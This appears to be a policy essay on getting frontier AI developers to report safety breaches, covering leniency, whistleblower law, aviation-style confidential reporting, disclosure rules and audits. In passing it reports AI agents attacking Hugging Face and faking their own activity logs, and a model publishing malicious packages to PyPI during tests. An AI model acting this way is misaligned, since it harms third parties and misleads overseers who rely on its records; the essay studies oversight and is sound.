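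Kaplow and Shavell propose reducing the penalty for self-reporting by a lot when the authority has little evidence and by a little when it already has a lot. By that standard, Anthropic would have earned more leniency than OpenAI in July 2026, because Hugging Face was already investigating OpenAI's breach.

Some violators stay silent for less calculating reasons. They may underestimate the risk of detection, or not realise they committed a violation. A reduced penalty for self-reporting won't lead a company to report a breach if its engineers don't know what its framework promises.

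### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks and meets the other conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. If the company found the violation by chance, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. In either case, the agency can take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules, which removes much of the incentive to skip an expensive precaution on purpose. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of the company.

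The conditions address most of the problems in the model:

- The company must report within 21 days of discovering the violation.
- It must do so before the agency or somebody else would probably have found the violation.
- It must correct the violation, normally within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another.
- It must not have committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years.
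- The violation must not have caused serious actual harm or an imminent and substantial danger.

The missed evaluation would fit this policy well. It caused no harm, the developer could correct it quickly, and outsiders probably wouldn't have found it. But the engineer seems to have found it by chance, so the developer might get only the 75% reduction. That isn't enough if the chance of detection is 10%, since even Kaplow and Shavell's basic model requires a 90% discount.

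Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies used the policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), comparing EPA-regulated facilities that disclosed violations with those that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the model, since recent enforcement makes a company expect to be caught and immunity makes reporting less risky. The study can't show how many violations went undisclosed, so enforcement might also have increased disclosure by making facilities look harder for problems.

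Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated the disclosures as a sign of good conduct and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere, which seems to have been justified on average.

In a more cautious 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short reported fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. They found no such evidence for facilities with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxed inspections for every company that reported its own violations could therefore be making a mistake with the companies that most needed watching. Frontier AI developers have hardly any compliance history, so a regulator would struggle to tell which kind it was dealing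 with.

Companies may also disclose mainly minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more often concerned missing reports than pollution. These disclosures still have some value, because a regulator can't do much without records. But an AI regulator shouldn't judge a safe harbour by the number of reports it attracts, because developers could report dozens of late documents without disclosing that they had skipped an evaluation.

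Companies seem to keep their promises to police themselves more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them, according to *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about Short and Toffel's research. Short adds that campaigners can be "another set of eyeballs", as the Midas Project has tried to be for AI.

### Who might find out?

After the events of 2026, a developer whose agents attack someone can reasonably expect the victim or an outside researcher to notice, but neither would notice the missed evaluation. Government testers have a better chance of noticing it if they ask for the developer's own test results, though they may not be free to act on what they find. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office, which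 raised doubts about their independence. A developer on good terms with the White House might expect more lenient treatment from such a centre.

That leaves the external auditors whom companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord, and the companies' own employees. The number of people who know about a breach can greatly affect the chance that the authorities learn of it. If five people know and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With twenty people, it is 33%, close to the level at which the developer in the table would start to report publicly under the safe harbour. If legal protection raised each person's chance from 2% to 4%, the chance with twenty people would rise to 56%, and the developer would have reason to report even without leniency.

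These calculations assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They may all be afraid of the same manager, or each may assume that someone else has spoken up, as many of the doctors in the 2010 survey did. The real chance could be much lower.

Several laws could encourage an employee to speak:

- **California's SB 53** protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them at least monthly what is happening with their report.
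- **California's general whistleblower law** protects other employees too, if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law and report it to a government agency. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, a missed evaluation should qualify.
- **The EU's Whistleblower Directive** has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff.
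- **US securities law** offers money. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. But the tip must concern a violation of securities law, for example a company telling investors that it tests every model when it knows that it doesn't.

SB 53's protection covers only certain jobs. An engineer who finds a missed evaluation while working on something else may not be covered, and would then have to rely on the general law. She might need a lawyer to find this out. A simpler rule would protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and who reports a suspected breach of its framework in good faith.

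Whistleblower protection and safe harbours can reinforce each other. Executives who know that an employee could go to the Attorney General have a reason to report the breach first. But a company might also respond to that risk by limiting how many people know about its failures, which would make them less likely to be detected and harder to fix. A regulator could partly counter this by asking to see internal records of who learned what, and when.

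### What makes honesty expensive

A useful report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. The company's lawyers will therefore want to leave out the parts other developers could learn most from.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package on PyPI, a public code repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, although Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking for such packages. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, connected the case with Erin Kenneally's question, asked a year earlier, of whether a company's insurance would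 cover lawsuits over unauthorised access or malicious code by its AI agents. An insurer that wants to refuse a claim, or a victim who wants to make one, can now use Anthropic's own account as a starting point.

Prosecution is a smaller risk when a model acted without instructions, because US computer crime law generally requires intent. But executives may still worry about records showing that staff saw warnings and let the work continue. Regulators can lower that risk only for the cases they control. For example, a promise from one federal agency doesn't bind California's Attorney General or a private plaintiff.

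A stock market listing can give a developer reasons both to hide a breach and to disclose it. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026, and news of a serious breach could reduce what investors would pay for its shares. But a company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for leaving important facts out of its listing documents, which makes it riskier to stay silent about a breach that would matter to investors. A single missed evaluation may not matter to them unless it suggests that the company's controls are generally unreliable.

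### The White House recommendation of 12 November

In October the US administration was still relying on the threat of legal action. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and predicted disputes over who would pay. The Super Intelligence Force had just warned developers to report incidents or face unspecified consequences.

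A month later the task force changed its approach. Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that at a White House meeting on 12 November its officials recommended that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. An unnamed official said the task force thought the old standards for regulatory action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information.

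Other accounts describe the beneficiaries differently. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an official statement that the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and power companies, could reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for companies that suffered attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. Relief for the victims of AI attacks is therefore better documented than relief for the developers whose models carry them out.

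Giving relief to victims, rather than to developers, could put more pressure on developers to report. A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent may reveal that its own security was poor, and its regulator could punish it for that. If the regulator promises not to, more banks will come forward, and a developer whose agents caused the damage will be more likely to be found out. Relief for developers makes reporting less harmful to them but does not make detection more likely.

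There is a reasonable case for extending relief to developers as well. Nobody yet knows how courts will treat damage caused by AI agents, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to say as little as possible. A year of leniency could bring in reports that would help the government write better rules. The time limit would also let agencies withdraw the offer if companies abused it.

But leniency encourages reporting only if a company must report to get it. If an agency stopped punishing a whole class of incidents for 12 months, the penalty for staying silent would also fall, and the developer would have even less reason to report. Shorouk's account mentions the aim of encouraging reports but not a requirement to file one. An offer that agencies might keep renewing would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, as in the example of the evaluation that cost more than a confession.

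The recommendation would have little effect on the missed evaluation, because it concerns cybersecurity incidents and the agencies that received it have no general duty to punish a developer for breaking its own framework. California has a law against that, but the task force can't waive the state's penalties.

Private businesses may have a more immediate worry about losing the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies when they share information about digital threats with each other and with the government. The Act was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress let it lapse, a company might hesitate to share evidence of an attack even if its regulator had promised leniency, because some of the monitoring that produced the evidence could break wiretapping or surveillance laws.

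### A trial that could show whether leniency works

GovAI's proposal to try out safe harbours has a better chance of working because it also demands measures, such as preserving data and independent investigations, that would make it riskier for a developer to hide a breach. A developer that expected investigators to find the evidence anyway would have a stronger reason to accept the safe harbour.

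A trial could borrow the EPA's main conditions. To get a reduced penalty, a developer would have to report a breach soon after discovering it and before anyone else found it, and repair the fault. It would lose the reduction if the same fault happened again. The trial should cover broken commitments as well as incidents, or the developer with the missed evaluation couldn't use it. The regulator should also say in advance which penalties it will reduce and which authorities have agreed to do the same, since a company's lawyers would give little weight to a vague promise of "credit".

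The result would be hard to interpret from the reports alone. If the number of reports doubled, developers might have become more honest, or they might have had twice as many breaches. If it stayed low, there might have been little to report. The regulator would have to check some developers at random during the trial and count the breaches they had not reported.

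## Who should see a breach report?

In the invented example, the developer would lose about $200,000 by reporting its missed evaluation in confidence and $2 million by reporting it publicly. A regulator that promises secrecy can therefore expect more reports. But a rival won't check for the same gap if it never hears about it, and the public can't judge a developer whose failures are kept secret. A single disclosure rule for the whole report would sacrifice one of these aims, so it makes sense to ask who needs each part and how soon.

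### Reasons for secrecy

Some reports contain dangerous technical detail, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Any developer whose model has the same weakness needs that detail at once, but everyone else can wait until the weakness is fixed. A few details should never be made public, such as pathogen-making instructions that a model wrote during a test.

Trade secrets need protection mainly from competitors. Regulators don't sell AI models, so a company has little reason to hide its training methods from a regulator that can keep files secure.

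Personal data includes the names of employees who made mistakes and any user chats that appear in the evidence. Other developers can learn from a failure without either. Deleting names from chat logs may not be enough to protect users. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have studied ways to re-identify people in data a company thought it had anonymized.

The fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason to keep reports confidential. If a model damaged somebody's computers, hiding the report from the victim protects the developer at the victim's expense. But the fear does lead companies to write vague reports. A legislature can reduce this fear without keeping reports from everyone, by limiting what an authority may do with them.

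### Reasons for disclosure

People put at risk by a breach need to hear about it first. They need to know what happened to their systems and whose model did it, even if the developer hasn't finished its investigation. In 2026 they often waited a long time. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened.

Other developers need to know which control failed and how to check for the same fault. They usually don't need the company's name, and a week's delay in telling them may do little damage.

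Public accountability requires naming the company, because customers, investors and voters want to know which company broke which promise and whether it has fixed the fault. But they can wait some weeks for an accurate account.

Some risks are too urgent for these stages. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes raising the alarm before any harm occurs if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The missed evaluation meets part of the last condition, because the developer can't see whether its rivals have the same gap. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the untested model can do, which nobody knows until the developer runs the evaluation.

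### How aviation collects confidential reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of confidential reporting. The system was a response to a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. Those pilots had told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

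The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the private pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which does research on aviation but doesn't regulate it, to receive the reports. NASA has run the system since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it and grants the legal protection.

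NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends it online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may telephone the person who wrote the report to ask questions.
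4. NASA removes the identifying information and returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a date stamp. The strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
5. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA removes the names of companies as well as people. In Wei and Heim's terms, the system is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is until it has finished its analysis. If the reports were anonymous from the start, the analysts couldn't ring anyone to clear up a confusing detail.

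The reporter gets two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation prevents the agency from using a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the violation in some other way, investigate it and put a finding on record. Even then, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
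- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA also does not promise confidentiality for reports of accidents or crimes. It passes them to the authorities with the names still on them. A pilot who crashes gets neither confidentiality nor protection from a fine or suspension. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake can report it safely. If the pilot did it deliberately but committed no crime, NASA still keeps the report confidential, but the FAA can impose a fine or suspension if it learns of the violation another way.

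### What two million reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, so people trust the system enough to use it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 278 reports. Some alerts have led to fixes. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

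The numbers are a much weaker guide to how safe flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop isn't evidence that pilots became more careful. People also have more reason to report a violation that could lose them their licence than a hazard they noticed. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other animals reached the FAA's reporting systems. There is no similar estimate for the mistakes that pilots report to NASA, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make.

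According to a 2018 AOPA article, only about 7% of the reports had reached the public database in full. NASA also can't make anyone act on its alerts, so it has to rely on airports, airlines and the FAA to fix the problems it finds.

ASRS also relies on individuals, while the proposed duty to report AI breaches would fall on companies. An AI version could take reports from engineers, but the FAA's waiver would help them little because they have no licence to lose and mainly fear their employer. Removing their names from reports would therefore matter more to them than a promise of leniency.

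ASRS is voluntary, but reports required by law can be confidential too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU aviation regulation that covers both compulsory and voluntary reports and requires authorities to remove identifying details. The regulation also follows a principle called "just culture", under which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but can still be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The paper suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act's incident reports.

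### Can removing names work with six developers?

Hundreds of thousands of people hold pilot's licences in the United States, so an anonymous report about a misheard instruction could have come from almost any of them. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If one of them reports a breach without giving its name, each of the others knows the report came from one of five rivals. A mention of a code-writing model released in March may then be enough to identify the company.

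Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the evaluations described in a report can identify the developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough to each contain several reports. That works for aviation, where NASA receives about 400 reports each working day. If AI developers filed ten serious breach reports a year, any category containing several of them might be as broad as "failure of an internal control", which would not help another developer find the fault.

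The industry body could send members a question instead of a report. It could ask every member, including the one that reported the breach, to confirm within a week that each model its staff use has a result for every promised evaluation. Members would learn what to look for without reading about anyone's failure. If several found gaps, the reporting member's answer would not stand out.

Removing names works better for the missed evaluation than for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company knew the model existed, so rivals can't match the warning to a public event. But gossip spreads easily between companies that hire each other's researchers, and the secret may last only a few months. Removing names can protect employees and delay publicity, but developers who want longer-lasting protection should look to legal limits on how reports are used.

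### How a government report becomes public

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The leading case on voluntary safety reports concerned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that inspects American nuclear plants.

INPO had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on safety problems, on condition that the agency didn't pass them on. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked for copies. Courts then treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

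In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information the government had compelled a company to hand over. For volunteered information it adopted an easier test, which was met if the company would customarily keep such information from the public. INPO's reports met it, so the agency could withhold them. The group had argued that regulators and companies could use this rule to hide information the regulator had the power to demand. The majority replied that the Act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

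Under that ruling, a voluntary breach report was safer from publication than a compulsory one. The Supreme Court largely removed the difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested the amounts individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised secrecy, even if the company cannot show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary, so an AI agency that wants candid reports would do well to promise secrecy in writing.

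Other rules limit the exemption. Since 2016 an agency that withholds a record has had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm from releasing it. In 2023 the Washington appeals court ruled that information doesn't become "commercial" merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A description of how a developer tests its products would probably still qualify, but the bare fact that the developer broke a promise might not, even if it would drive customers away.

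Exemption 4 doesn't stop Congress from demanding a report, or a court from ordering a company to produce its own records in a lawsuit. Lawyers often try to protect an internal investigation through legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the federal practices of October 2026 don't address privilege, and recommends running such investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But most federal appeals courts hold that once a company gives a privileged document to the government, it can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress has made an exception for banks that give documents to their supervisors, and it could do the same for AI developers.

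### The rules in the AI laws

California avoids most of this argument because SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and reports from certain employees from the state's public records law. The state can still pass them to other authorities, though officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The public gets only the anonymised annual summary, which will have to be very vague if only two or three companies have reported anything.

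New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. These exemptions are more likely to cover a training method than an embarrassing lapse. The new office that will administer the RAISE Act is also due to publish annual reports.

The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain under it, including what developers of the most capable models submit. It also preserves the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings. An EU official could therefore warn other developers about a fault without revealing the secrets of the developer that reported it. Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial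 interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

A breach report is easier to keep confidential when fewer offices hold a copy. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending law of 2026, requires a defined group of providers to send serious incident reports directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

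### When rivals exchange reports

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information can be part of such an agreement, especially if it concerns prices or future products. A breach report might reveal what a developer's unreleased model can do and when the company plans to sell it. If rivals then postponed their own launches, a prosecutor could suspect that they had agreed to do so. Even if they had a good safety reason, customers would have had fewer products to choose from.

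The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, says it built its information-sharing agreement to comply with antitrust law. The agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning evaluations. These limits should keep members from sharing information about prices and launch dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that details of how members use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the Forum's own account of how well the limits work.

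One of the nine purposes is improving internal policies and compliance procedures, and a rival would use news of the missed evaluation for that. But the agreement doesn't cover such news, so the Forum would have to add a category for failures of a developer's own controls and tell members to leave out release plans.

American law already gives some exchanges of information firmer protection. In 2014 the two federal antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026, exempted this sharing from antitrust law. Developers couldn't rely on either protection to share information about a missed evaluation, because that isn't a cyber threat.

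A government supervisor can also reduce the antitrust risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court dismissed an antitrust claim over the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. If Congress gave a supervisor similar power over a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a reporting rule that the supervisor approved might get similar protection. A voluntary association could reduce the risk more simply by having its own staff receive each report and send out only the warning, so that rivals never read one another's accounts.

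### What should go to governments and what to other developers?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues, proposes that only government receive details of how a developer builds and uses its models, such as training data, computing power and planned applications. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on evaluation results, incidents, near misses, safeguards and internal procedures.

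A report of a dangerous use would therefore give rivals an account of what happened but no details of the model's architecture or training. Some information is hard to classify. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model a better product. The proposal gives examples from cybersecurity and biology but does not define the exact boundary.

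Kolt and colleagues would also vary how much each recipient sees. Other developers and outside experts could receive reports without the company's name, while government bodies that can protect the information would see the name. Within government, evidence about biological weapons might go only to a biosecurity agency. Each developer could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, to discourage it from withdrawing when a report becomes embarrassing.

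Sharing information only with developers that contribute it would stop companies from benefiting without taking part, but it is a bad rule for urgent warnings. If a developer outside the scheme has the same fault, its users are just as much at risk. The industry body could reserve detailed reports for contributors and send brief warnings to everyone.

The proposal has two larger gaps. It gives the general public no direct access to reports, although independent experts could represent the public's interests to some extent. It also does not specify when each recipient should receive reports, or whether governments should receive them before other developers do.

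### Recipients, contents and deadlines

The following arrangement fills those gaps for serious breaches. Some of its deadlines come from existing rules and practices. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, allows 30 days for a violation. Many security researchers give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The other deadlines are judgements about how long each recipient can reasonably wait.

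| Recipient | What it receives | What the sender leaves out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and organisations at risk | What happened, whose model was involved and how to protect themselves | Other victims' details | 24 hours after the developer identifies them |
| Regulator | A short notice, then a full account with names and evidence | Personal data it doesn't need | 72 hours after discovery; full account within 30 days |
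| Industry body | The broken commitment, how the control failed and the planned repair | Model design, release plans, personal data | 72 hours after discovery |
| Other developers | Which control failed and how to check for the same fault | The same, and the developer's name | 7 days after the industry body hears |
| Independent experts, bound to secrecy | Evidence about the risk and the repair | Model design, personal data | 30 days after discovery |
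| The public | The developer's name, the broken commitment, how long the breach lasted, any harm and the repair | Trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker | 90 days after discovery, or sooner if people need to protect themselves |

Suppose the engineer discovers the missed evaluation on 1 March. By 4 March the developer tells the regulator and the industry body that its staff used a model for six weeks without a promised test and have now stopped using it. The developer hasn't found anyone outside the company who needs a warning, but it must search the model's records to be sure. By 11 March the industry body has asked every developer to check its own list of models, so the rival can find its own gap.

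The regulator receives the full account by 31 March, including the result of the late evaluation. If that result shows that the model can help make a biological weapon, only the regulator and a few cleared experts receive the test questions and answers. Other developers need to know only that a model of this type may be able to do this and that they should test for it.

By 30 May the developer publishes its name, the promise it broke and what it has changed. The regulator could postpone publication if a dangerous fault had not been fixed, but it should have to give a reason and a new date. The 90 days are much shorter than the twelve months that American audit firms get to fix their quality controls in private, because an AI company may release several new models in a year.

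Publishing the developer's name restores much of the incentive to stay silent, though a heavy penalty for concealment would partly offset this. The regulator could also permanently withhold names from reports on near misses and minor lapses, where other developers have the most to learn and the public has the least need to know whom to blame. Similarly, pilots can report mistakes to NASA in confidence but can't use the system to hide a crash.

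## How can members be checked, and what about developers outside the scheme?

A timetable for disclosure has no effect on a developer that never files a report. Whoever runs a reporting scheme has to check whether each developer is a member, keeps its safety commitments, and reports the breaches it finds. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by missing an evaluation every month but promptly reporting each lapse. A developer with no reports on file may be careful, or it may be hiding breaches.

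### What a register of members should show

Membership is the easiest thing to check, because the industry body decides who belongs. It should publish a register, so that customers, insurers and regulators can look a developer up. Each entry should give:

- the developer's legal name, and the affiliates and models that its membership covers;
- the date it joined and its present status, which may be active, suspended, expelled or resigned;
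- the reason for any suspension and what the developer must do to end it;
- the safety framework it has promised to follow, including earlier versions;
- the date of its last outside audit and the auditor's name;
- any breaches that it has made public.

Former members should stay on the register for some years. Otherwise a developer could hide a bad record by resigning, much as some financial advisers have escaped FINRA's oversight by moving to a different regime. The entry should also show whether an investigation was open when the developer left. Customers would learn a lot from knowing, for example, that a developer resigned two days after the industry body asked for records.

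Good standing is weak evidence that a developer is safe. The developer in the invented case would have a clean entry until someone discovered the missed evaluation. Membership may even appeal most to firms with something to hide, as the chemical industry's programme did to heavy polluters.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to give the state's emergency agency identifying details and points of contact, and to renew them every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Officials can use this early register to contact developers, but they will need other ways to check whether developers keep their promises.

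### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | A promised step with no record of completion; a breach that staff knew about and the company didn't report | Anything outside the auditor's assignment or sample |
| Evaluator inside the company | Problems in training and internal use while they are happening | Work that the company keeps off limits, or that a small team has no time to read |
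| Preserved logs | What models and staff did, and when | Activity that nobody recorded; entries that somebody altered |
| Sworn statement by an executive | Nothing directly, but the executive has a reason to look for breaches before signing | Breaches that the executive doesn't know about or lies about |
| Comparison with reports from affected parties | Incidents that the developer overlooked or kept quiet | Breaches that affect nobody outside the company |

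An auditor's chance of finding a lapse depends on how it chooses what to examine. Suppose the developer's staff use 40 models and one of them has not been evaluated. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 25% chance of including that model. An auditor who asks for the evaluation results of all 40 will find the gap, provided the list of models is complete. Since the developer writes the list, the auditor should compare it with records kept for other reasons, such as computing bills and staff permissions.

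To check whether the developer reports its breaches, the auditor would have to read the messages and meeting notes in which staff discussed possible lapses, and see whether the company reported each one or wrote down a good reason for not doing so. If the auditor finds a breach that nobody at the company knew about, the developer has broken a commitment but hasn't concealed anything.

An evaluator who works inside the company can see more than an annual auditor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from it,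 but the missed evaluation supports its argument, since testing the finished model wouldn't reveal it.

The volume of material seriously hampers checks. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

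A missing log is evidence of a skipped test only where the company must file a record of every evaluation. Logging can also fail along with the control it is supposed to document, as it did when Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their own activity logs, so developers should promptly copy logs to storage that neither the agents nor the team under review can alter.

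American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule for AI developers could require an executive to swear every quarter that the company has kept its commitments, apart from any listed breaches, and has reported every serious breach it knows of. An executive who asked no questions could sign this honestly, so the statement should also describe the checks behind it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who studies AI governance, suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on evaluations. An officer who approved a test that never took place could then lose the licence and be unable to do the same job at another developer.

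Reports from victims and outside researchers allow a rough estimate of how many incidents a developer leaves out of its own reports. If outsiders identify ten incidents at one developer, and the developer reported four of them, that suggests it reports about 40% of its incidents. If it has reported 20 in total, the real number may be around 50. The estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. In practice, outsiders are more likely to notice a dramatic attack and the developer is more likely to report it, so the true share is probably below 40%.

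California's lawsuit against OpenAI may allow a comparison like this. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state has to set out the evidence for each incident in court, a regulator could compare that evidence with what OpenAI had disclosed.

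### The audit laws of Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds for large developers as California's law. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the audit should cover any evaluations promised in them.

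The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if it hasn't, explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and publish a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

This is the first of the state laws that could make the missed evaluation public even if no employee speaks up. But if the lapse happened in February 2028 and the auditor finished its report in December, the public might not read about it until January 2029. The wording also might let an auditor leave out a single missed test if they consider it compatible with substantial compliance. State officials could prevent this by asking auditors to list every broken commitment, whatever their overall verdict.

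California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors in September, and neither requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, which it calls *independent verification organisations*. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to qualify and when one should lose the designation. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court may consider the audit if somebody later sues over harm from the model, although it won't settle the case.

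Under SB 813, a designated auditor must report to the state every year on its own methods, governance and funding, but it need not tell the state if it discovers that a client has missed an evaluation.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest mentions only the period of the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer soon after auditing it has a reason to be lenient,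 as the leak of inspection plans to KPMG showed.

Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California has to open its register, so the first auditors may begin work with little official scrutiny of their qualifications.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

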